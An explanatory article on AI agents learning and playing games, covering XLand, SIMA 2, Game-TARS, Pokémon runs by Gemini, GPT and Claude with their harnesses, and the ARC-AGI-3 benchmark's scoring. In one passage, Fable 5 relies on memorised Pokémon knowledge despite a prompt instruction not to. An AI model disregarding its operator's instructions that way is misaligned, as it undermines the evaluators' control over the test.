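DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) can improve at a new task while its weights stay fixed. It trained in XLand, a program that generates small 3D worlds with objects, a goal, and rules about what happens when objects touch. For example, a black cube and a yellow ball might vanish on contact and leave a purple pyramid, which the agent needs for its goal. XLand can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks and can hide some or all of the rules from the agent.

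The agent gets several attempts at each task. The world resets between attempts, but the network's memory of earlier attempts remains, and reinforcement learning rewards the total score over all of them. Suppose one agent repeats its first guess and scores 2 points in each of three attempts, for a total of 6. Another spends its first attempt finding out which objects combine and scores nothing, then scores 5 points in each of the next two, for a total of 10. Because the second total is higher, training makes this kind of experimenting more likely. DeepMind also kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage.

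After training, DeepMind froze the weights and tested the agent on tasks it had not seen. Its scores rose over a handful of attempts, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as quickly as people did. The agent kept what it learned about each task in its memory, as a language model keeps the record of a game in its prompt.

So within XLand, a system does not have to train on each new task. But the test tasks had the same controls and the same kinds of objects and hidden rules as the training tasks. A team could probably do something similar for Tidewalk by generating millions of games with tides, timers and traps and allowing the agent a few attempts at each. The resulting agent might quickly discover an unfamiliar tide, but it would not be able to play chess.

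### SIMA 2: adding game training to Gemini

DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial 3D games with a keyboard and mouse and follow instructions such as "Find a campfire". *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports that the first version completed 34% of a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, while experienced players completed 60%. A version that didn't receive the instructions completed 11%. DeepMind also tested SIMA on games held out of its imitation training, but Luo and colleagues note that its image-reading networks had already trained on pictures from some of them, though not from Goat Simulator 3.

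*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the second version of the SIMA agent, built around Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family. The model receives the screen image and an instruction, and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It gets no data from inside the game. Gemini supplies the knowledge of language and the world, so the agent can act on "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato" even though no training example used that wording.

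Most of the game training consisted of imitating human players. The team mixed recordings of the players with some of Gemini's ordinary training data so the model would keep its other abilities. The larger Gemini Pro wrote reasoning and dialogue for a smaller set of recordings. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The training covered three research environments and seven commercial games: Valheim, Satisfactory, No Man's Sky, Space Engineers, Wobbly Life, Hydroneer and Goat Simulator 3.

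SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 succeeded 65% of the time on tasks in these environments, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. The people had played the games before but often ran out of time, since some tasks allowed only three seconds.

The SIMA Team also tested Gemini without the game training. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. So for fast 3D games in 2025, a general-purpose model did depend on game training. To find out whether it needed training on each particular game, the team tested on two games it had left out of the training.

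SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than ten percentage points in both of the games it wasn't trained on: ASKA, a survival game released in 2024, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. In MineDojo, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the first SIMA did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. The team tried each category in 15 starting worlds, so completing tasks in 26 of the 50 doesn't mean a 52% success rate.

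For comparison, people who had played other video games but not these completed 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks on their first attempts. They had written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing such a game for the first time, but cautions against reading much into the comparison because people tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

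People perform worst on their first attempt. The team used that attempt because people learn the mechanics and the layout within two or three tasks and then no longer count as new players. SIMA 2 has a short memory and fixed weights during these tests, so it probably improves much less over the same few tasks.

The two held-out games are also fairly close to SIMA 2's training. ASKA is about Vikings who gather wood, craft tools and fight, and so is Valheim, one of the seven commercial games SIMA 2 trained on, though ASKA's menus, villagers and appearance were new. Minecraft looks quite different from the training games, but Gemini's training data included a great deal of writing about it, and the SIMA Team chose it partly to find out how much that knowledge would help. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement of the system, gives the example of applying the concept of "mining" in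 one game to "harvesting" in another, which is useful transfer, but between very similar activities.

The Gunk, a story-driven game, was a harder case. The player cleans up a planet with a suction device, which was unlike anything SIMA 2 had used in training. SIMA 2 inferred from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it should hold down the mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person telling it what to do at each stage. SIMA 2 received its goals as instructions in all of these games, so the tests don't show whether it could discover a game's goals on its own.

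SIMA 2 could also keep learning by training on its own attempts at tasks. In the game ASKA, one copy of Gemini proposed tasks and another rated videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its rated attempts, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience. Gemini's ratings were used both to train the agent and to measure its progress, so part of the gain could come from learning what Gemini rates highly. But the improved agent also got further when a person directed it through the game, and it built a shelter within an hour. The training needed no human recordings of ASKA, but it was still task-specific.

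Training on games made SIMA 2 worse at some other tasks. It scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but the drop in science seems more than minor.

In NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result. He noted that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded, and described real-time play from the screen alone as "hard mode". But Popular Science reports that he and his colleagues think such models have a long way to go before they match a human gamer.

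### Game-TARS: twenty thousand hours of keyboard and mouse

*Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance that trained on many more games. It has three commands, which move the mouse by some distance, click a mouse button, or press one or more keys. Many earlier agents called functions made for one game, such as a ready-made crafting command in Minecraft. Keyboard and mouse commands take longer to learn, but recordings from any computer game fit the same format.

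The team started from a model that could already read text and pictures, and trained it on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games. The training data also included picture captions, questions about images, and records of agents writing code or using websites. Some human players said what they were thinking while they played. The team transcribed this speech and matched it to the players' actions so that the model could learn when to stop and reason.

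Imitating such recordings has a pitfall. In more than 90% of steps, the player simply keeps doing what they were doing the step before, such as holding down the key to walk forward. A model can predict most actions correctly by always repeating the last one, and never learn when to turn. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each step a weight in the training loss:

weight = (1/2)^(k − 1)

where k is the number of steps in a row that have had the same action. A new action gets a weight of 1, its first repetition 1/2 and the next 1/4. With this change, the model predicted fewer actions correctly overall (47% instead of 59%), but on steps where the action changed, its accuracy rose from 12% to 39%. Its success rate on Minecraft combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

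The team also varied the controls during training. It might replace the W key with X in a recording and state in the prompt that X now means "move forward", so the model had to use the prompt instead of relying on the usual keys. It also randomly rescaled mouse movements, because the same movement turns the view by different amounts in different games. The same approach, training on variations of whatever might change in the test, helped some of the narrower agents.

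The team tested Game-TARS on four unseen browser games from the website Poki. Race was scored by the time to the first checkpoint, Jump-Only by the number of levels completed in 20 seconds, Temple Run by the points scored in 20 seconds, and Airplane Flying by the points scored before the first failure. GPT-5 also played, as did at least four people per game who had never played it before. Both models received the same prompt, which gave the basic rules and controls, and the games paused while the models computed their next action.

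The smaller version of Game-TARS beat the newcomers in Jump-Only and Airplane Flying and came close to them in most of the other games. Wang and colleagues also report that it outperformed general models in unseen 3D games, but GPT-5 was the only general model in this test. The scores are each model's best of at least five runs and the best human results, so they are a poor measure of typical play. Only about four people played each game, so one skilled or clumsy newcomer could also change the outcome.

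These games were new to Game-TARS, but it had trained on other racing and action games, so running, jumping and racing were familiar. A 20-second test leaves no time to discover complicated rules, and the prompt had already explained the basic ones, so the test mostly measures whether a player can steer and react. The team's tests on ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, also relied on familiar skills. Game-TARS beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost all of the four maps, but its training had included other shooters.

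The clearest evidence that training on other games helps comes from Minecraft, although Game-TARS had also trained on Minecraft itself. Adding 200 billion tokens (fragments of text or images) from other games raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding picture data and records of agents doing other computer work raised it to 72%.

### Agents from 2026

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used even more gameplay, 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games. It came from videos in which streamers show a picture of their gamepad in the corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A separate network read the buttons from this picture, so the researchers got the players' actions without hiring anyone to play. NitroGen takes one frame and outputs the next 16 actions, but it cannot read instructions.

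In their paper's summary, Magne and colleagues describe NitroGen as transferring effectively to unseen games, with up to 52% relative improvement. They measured this after further training on the new game. They held one game out of the broad training, trained NitroGen on a limited amount of play from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained only on that play. They did this for two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a dungeon game seen from above. Across different amounts of play, the average improvement was 10%, which would turn a success rate of 40% into 44%. The 52% was the best result, for one type of task with 30 hours of play. Training on a thousand games therefore helped modestly, and the new game still needed its own training.

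Luo and colleagues describe Game2Player, in which one AI agent adapted web games into 568 practice environments while others played them. Training on 307 hours of this play raised a small model's progress on a separate set of browser games from 30.0% to 53.1%. *Lmgame Bench* reports a much smaller experiment, in which training a language model on Sokoban and Tetris improved its performance on a range of other tasks.

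In a November 2026 study that Luo and colleagues also cover, a small model learned from rule-based programs on two or three browser games and then played two others. On the first task, it succeeded in 26 of 30 runs in one new game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the best of the other models tested succeeded in 19 and 12. Every model failed all 30 runs of a longer second task, which ended after 100 steps, too few for any player to reach the goal. The small model made the most partial progress on that task in only one of the two games.

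Models without special game training have meanwhile become much better at games that pause while they compute. Luo and colleagues report scores on four public tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and for an early version of Gamer, a far smaller model trained on about 2,400 hours of play. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 and Gamer 33.9 when the games were paused for each computation. When the games kept running, their averages fell to 17.6 and 29.5. In these tests, the game-trained model's advantage was speed, and it disappeared when the larger model had time to compute.

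Luo and colleagues trained models in 120 configurations, varying the amount of play, the variety of games and the size of the model. They report two phases of learning. Early training improved play across games because the model was learning to use the interface, for instance how key presses and mouse movements change the view. Later training taught it about particular worlds, and those gains reached only the training games and related ones. More variety helped with related games but did little for distant ones. This fits SIMA 2's success in ASKA, and it suggests that adding more games of the same few kinds would not prepare an agent for a game with very different rules.

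*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) looked at rules more directly, by training networks to predict the next screen in simple grid games. The researchers trained on up to 20 games and tested on five others. Without further training, no network predicted more than 3% of the new games' screens exactly. After training on 1,000 recorded moves from the new games, networks that had started with more games got fewer of the changed squares wrong. The error rate fell from 35.2% to 31.5% as the number of earlier games grew to eight, then levelled off. The networks predicted screens but didn't play the games. The researchers also tuned the further training on the same five games, so the figures may be somewhat too favourable.

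## Language models playing Pokémon with software help

Pokémon suits a language model better than the fast 3D games that SIMA 2 plays, because usually nothing happens until the player presses a button. In Red and Blue, two nearly identical games for Nintendo's Game Boy, the player explores a region, captures creatures and trains them to fight, and wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders. The player then goes through a cave called Victory Road and faces five final opponents. FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red, and Crystal and Emerald are later games set mostly in other regions. A human playthrough takes about 25 hours, according to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (qingze, 2026).

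There is no public evidence that developers trained their language models by having them play Pokémon. It is unclear how much the models depended on their harnesses and on training text about the games.

### From a few badges to finished games in 2025

The AI company Anthropic made Pokémon a public test in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early run took 35,000 actions to complete a small part of Pokémon Red (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, *The PokeAgent Challenge*, 2026). David Hershey of Anthropic also streamed Claude's attempts. In April, Bradshaw reported that the attempt then under way had used about 215,000 actions and had been stuck for a long time (*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, 2025).

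On March 28, 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, started a similar stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Blue. Gemini finished the game on May 2 after 813 hours, according to Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025). A second run, which began on May 22, took 406.5 hours. Both totals include the time the model spent computing its moves, and they are about 33 and 16 times qingze's figure for a person.

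OpenAI's models came next. In August 2025, TechRadar reported in *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* that o3 had finished Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470. GPT-5 played continuously for just under a week. The human speedrunning record is 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to TweakTown.

Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 17 days. It was racing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had won only four badges by then, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Gemini 3 Pro took 24,178 turns, as reported in Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro beats Pokémon Crystal in 24178 turns*.

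### Claude finishes Red, and two models play from screenshots

Claude took a year longer than Gemini to finish the game. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 post by a regular viewer of Hershey's stream, follows three versions of the model. Opus 4.5 took about 29,000 steps to reach an office building called Silph Co. and then spent more than 50,000 steps inside it. The key it needed was lying on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless. Opus 4.5 later spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, near the end of the game, in only about 30,000 steps but then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026.

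In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 had finished FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from inside the game. The next month, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness. Neither company said how many steps or hours its model took.

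qingze tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with a published harness of about 800 lines of code. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The run stopped at 2,000 turns, after about 6 hours and 45 minutes. This supports Anthropic's description of the harness, but one badge out of eight leaves most of the game unchecked.

Step counts from different runs are hard to compare because developers count steps differently. Comanici and colleagues count one action each time the model outputs a sequence of button presses. Walking fifteen squares might take fifteen steps in one harness and one in another. Opus 4.7 could enter longer button sequences than earlier versions of Claude, and a commenter on the post about its victory suspects that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

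### What the harnesses supplied

Gemini's harness in 2025 supplied much of the information that Gemini would otherwise have had to read from the screen. It took data from the game's memory, including the player's position, and built a text map as Gemini explored. The map labelled each explored square as ground, water, grass and so on, and recorded how often Gemini had visited it. Gemini played about as well when Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game. Its victory is therefore little evidence that it could play from the picture on the screen.

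Gemini could also use two sub-agents, which were copies of the model with specialized prompts. One planned routes and the other solved boulder puzzles, both by reasoning in text instead of running a program. A third copy reviewed the play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next.

Zhang changed the harness during the first run. For example, he added the route planner on April 14, when Gemini was stuck in a maze of floor tiles that push the player along. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his description of the project, he denies giving specific hints, except for telling Gemini to talk to a certain character twice because of a bug in the original game. He kept the harness fixed in the second run.

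Claude 3.7 Sonnet also received data from the game's memory, along with screenshots overlaid with coordinates. It could use a navigation tool to walk to any reachable square on the screen, while Gemini's planner could find a route across a whole explored map. A second copy of Claude criticized its play.

The table is ordered from the most game-specific help to the least. The order of the middle rows is a judgment call because developers described some harnesses only briefly.

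| Run | Game and result | Game-specific help | General help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run, 2025 | Blue, finished in 813 hours | Memory data, labelled text map, route and boulder sub-agents, human changes during the run | Goals, summaries, reviewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run, 2025 | Blue, finished in 406.5 hours | The same tools, with no changes during the run | Goals, summaries, reviewer |
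| Five models tested by Karten and colleagues, 2026 | Emerald, first badge only, best average 2 h 24 min | Route-finding program, battle and gym-puzzle sub-agents, some memory data | Summaries, self-review |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Red, finished in 6,470 steps | Small map of the surroundings | Goals, self-criticism |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Red, unfinished after 215,000 actions | Memory data, marked screenshots, on-screen navigation | Notes, summaries, critic |
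| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | Red, finished | Walkable squares marked | Notes, zoom, saved screenshots |
| Gemini, weaker harness, 2026 | Blue, finished | No map, ready-made sub-agents or labels for walkable squares | Route-finding code written by Gemini |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | FireRed, finished | None (screenshots only) | Not described |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's run, 2026 | FireRed, finished | None (screenshots only) | Not described |
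| Claude Fable 5, qingze's run, 2026 | FireRed, first badge in 1,785 turns | None (screenshots only) | Notes, summaries |

The details of GPT-5's harness come from Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*, which may not cover all the help GPT-5 received.

### The boulder puzzles in Victory Road

Both Gemini and Claude had trouble in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches to open the way. The player can't pull boulders, so a careless push can leave one stuck against a wall. On the cave's third floor, the player has to push one boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left, past other boulders, ladders and exits that look more promising.

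Gemini solved two of the four puzzles by itself in its first run but made slow progress on the third and fourth. Zhang then added the boulder sub-agent. The sub-agent's prompt explained how boulders move and instructed it to simulate a series of pushes in its reasoning, check them, and return a solution. With this prompt, Gemini solved some of the hardest puzzles on the first attempt. The sub-agent contained no solutions, and Gemini had written most of the prompt, but a person had recognized what kind of help Gemini needed.

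Claude first had trouble finding the switches. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.5 could not see them at all. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many squares for this to be practical, and Opus 4.6 began to doubt that there was a switch.

A commenter who had watched the same stream disagreed that the problem was poor vision, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the switch looked different from the rest of the floor but dismissed it as an item or decoration. According to the commenter, the model once wrote down what a switch looked like and used the note in later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files. If this is right, poor reasoning and memory also kept it stuck.

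Hershey added two tools before Opus 4.7's run. One enlarged part of the screen, and the other saved screenshots for later. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without enlarging anything, but it still took nearly a day on one puzzle to work out that it should keep pushing a boulder to the left, even though the switch's location was in its notes.

So the zoom tool probably wasn't what got Claude through the cave, but other things had changed as well. The harness now let Claude press the A button several times in one step, so it could run away from the cave's many random fights faster. By luck, Claude had also thrown away the item that teaches the move Dig, which earlier versions had used to leave caves when they were confused, resetting the puzzles. Nobody appears to have run Opus 4.6 with the new harness, so we can't separate the effect of the better model from those of the repeated button presses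 and the absence of Dig.

### Separating the model from the harness

Gemini's second run took half as long as its first, but this comparison has the same problem. Zhang had finished the harness by the second run, but he was also using a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had prompted it to act like a new player.

Even with the same harness, performance depends heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, often failed to find even simple routes using the same harness. Karten and colleagues ran five frontier models with one harness on Emerald, up to the first badge. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

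The same study also varied the harness. Models that finished the route with the Pokémon harness lost track of their progress in general harnesses made for programming, such as Claude Code. With no harness, they completed effectively 0% of the route. Karten and colleagues concluded that a harness is "a prerequisite for any progress". *Research Notes*, an informal test from April 2025, had also found that results depended heavily on the harness. But *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* found that adding a route finder and an exploring helper improved play only somewhat.

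Training on the game still had a clear advantage in the competition that Karten and colleagues organized in 2025. The winning team had a language model break the route into subgoals and write a script for each. They then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. Their system reached the first badge in 40 minutes and 13 seconds, about half the time an average person takes. The best entry that relied on a language model and a harness took 1 hour and 29 minutes. Pokémon Emerald kept running while the models computed, so slow replies counted against them. Specialist training doesn't guarantee a finished game either. In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines, Addis and colleagues trained agents on Red that could complete only its opening part.

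The runs of June and July 2026 are easier to interpret because the models got better results with less help. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with FireRed even with extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it without them. A weaker harness can't explain a better result, so the improvement must come mainly from the model, including anything it learned about FireRed in training. Gemini's later run on Blue, without its map and puzzle sub-agents, supports the same conclusion.

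Later models therefore needed less game-specific help, and some needed none for FireRed, but they still needed general help. qingze's harness replaced the history with a summary every 20 turns and gave the model its own notes every turn. Without something like this, a model would run out of room for the record of a full game. So Karten and colleagues' conclusion may still hold for memory but no longer holds for route finders and puzzle solvers.

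### Staying on course for hundreds of hours

A Pokémon run tests whether a model can pursue a goal through thousands of decisions and recover from its mistakes, which a 20-second browser game can't test. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost to the second gym leader, spent more than 24 hours training two creatures that are strong against hers, and won the rematch. To clear certain obstacles, it had to find an item that teaches a move, catch a creature able to learn it, add that creature to the team and teach it the move.

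Errors also last longer in a game this size. Comanici and colleagues describe false beliefs that entered Gemini's goals and summaries and took a very long time to remove, because the model kept reading them back. Gemini also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans when the record in its prompt grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, so more room for a model's history does not alone solve the problem.

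Claude's notes improved greatly between versions. qingze quotes an Anthropic comparison of two models after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three badges. Good notes let a model reuse a solution it has already found, but they don't make it reason well about what it sees.

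### Why a finished game says little about unfamiliar ones

Like the old text adventures in *TextQuests*, these games have published walkthroughs, and the models have clearly been trained on them. In qingze's run, Fable 5 wrote in its notes at turn 78 that it should collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219. The model wrote this note despite an instruction in the prompt not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

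Such knowledge can replace exploration, which would be the hardest part of the game for a newcomer. Gemini's first run got much further than Claude's early attempts partly because Gemini recalled that the way out of one city was behind a small tree that the player can cut down. Later versions of Claude had the same information.

Training data can also mislead a model. In Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes he wants tea, an item that does not exist in Blue. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea. Zhang's instruction to act like a new player seems to have prevented some such errors in the second run, but it may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge.

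qingze tried Fable 5 on Crystal with the same harness to see how it would do in a game it knew less well. It failed to cross an early route in 763 turns, although it understood that the ledges there could be crossed in only one direction. qingze attributes the difference to its much more detailed memory of FireRed. That is plausible, but the evidence is one session with several restarts, and Crystal has plenty of walkthroughs too. The model may just have missed a gap in the ledges.

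Walkthroughs don't explain everything the models did. In Blue, Gemini got trapped on a sloping road where the harness could not press buttons fast enough to escape. This couldn't happen to an ordinary player, so no guide would have covered it. After four hours of failed attempts, Gemini found a solution in Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. Gemini already had information about what Fly does, but it had to work out that the move would solve this problem.

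A better test would keep Pokémon's rules but change its map, so that remembered directions would be wrong. In July 2026, qingze planned to run Fable 5 on such a version with the same harness.

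## ARC-AGI-3: puzzle games without instructions

The Pokémon runs could not show whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because the models' training data contained so much about Pokémon. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to remove that advantage. The foundation's own studio wrote every game, and most are secret. The games come without stated rules or goals. The test measures how efficiently a player learns a new skill, which is how the foundation's co-founder François Chollet defines intelligence.

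### The games and the people who tried them

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so the player loses nothing by thinking slowly. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on the test, each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Tidewalk, the invented game in which land and water swap places, would work well as a single level.

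The designers allowed only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that things fall. They ruled out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. Every level after the first also had to remain unsolved after a million random moves.

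ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are deliberately easier, and the private ones share few mechanics with them. Scores on the public and semi-private sets therefore measure different things, though people often compare them.

To set a human baseline, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco during development. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions. A game could enter the test only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level was the upper median number of actions among the people who completed it, for example the third-lowest count when four or five people finished.

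### How the score works

The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the system took, then

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The game score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a very fast start doesn't make up for unfinished levels. The final score is the average over all games.

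Suppose Tidewalk is the third level of a six-level game and its human baseline is 40 actions. A model that takes 50 actions scores (40 ÷ 50)² = 0.64. One that takes 36 would get 1.23, which the cap reduces to 1.15. If the first model also scores 1.15, 1 and 0.25 on levels 1, 2 and 4 and then gets stuck, its game score is

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 21 ≈ 0.29

or 29%, where 21 is the sum of the six weights. The limit for completing four levels is 10 ÷ 21, or 48%, so it doesn't apply here.

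(The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level. The report's text gives 115% as the maximum, and Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, also apply the cap after squaring.)

Squaring heavily penalizes exploration. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only 25% of the credit. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, at which point finishing it would earn only 4% of the credit.

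A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. This is partly because the later levels count the most, and people who give up halfway miss them.

RHAE also doesn't measure how much thinking goes into each action. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $13 to $21 a game.

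### From 0.5% to 100%

*ARC-AGI-3* argued that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", because they reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback. It based this on results from the two earlier ARC tests, which use static puzzles instead of games. The best frontier model at launch scored 0.5% on the new games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found little change in May, but four months later one model completed almost all of the test.

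The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on results the foundation released on December 4. Faisal doesn't name the test set, but the foundation normally uses the semi-private games for official scores. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported the 100% score on November 18.

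| Date (2026) | Model | Test set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
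| August | Claude Opus 5 | Public | NVIDIA's AVO | 100% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | Public | Claude Code | 58.7% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | Public | Schema | 99.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |
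| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Probably semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Probably semi-private | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Probably semi-private | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |

Constantin (2026) says in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the Astra launch. Constantin gives the same two headline scores for Astra as ARC Prize does.

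Some comparisons from 2026 use scores from different test sets. The Decoder reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol played the public games and Opus 5 the semi-private ones. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so the difference between the sets could easily account for Sol's lead.

### What the Standard harness forgets

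The Standard harness discarded a reasoning model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI said in July that the model could still see a record of past moves with its own brief notes, but without that reasoning it had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also kept only the latest 175,000 characters of history. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell that is at most 42 screens. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions a level that takes people about 50 actions. Before a model finished a level that long, the harness would have dropped the record of its first moves and of all the earlier levels that had introduced the rules.

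OpenAI turned on two settings that its products already used. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and compaction replaces a long history with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder quotes Chollet as saying that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

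By September ARC Prize had two official harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $100).

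| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The two scores usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, were measured at different effort settings, maximum and high respectively. At equal effort, the gap between the Standard harness and the adapter ranges from 36 points at maximum to 60 at medium. More thinking per move helped a great deal under the Standard harness. It made almost no difference with the adapter, which was also cheaper, presumably because a model that retains its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work them out again.

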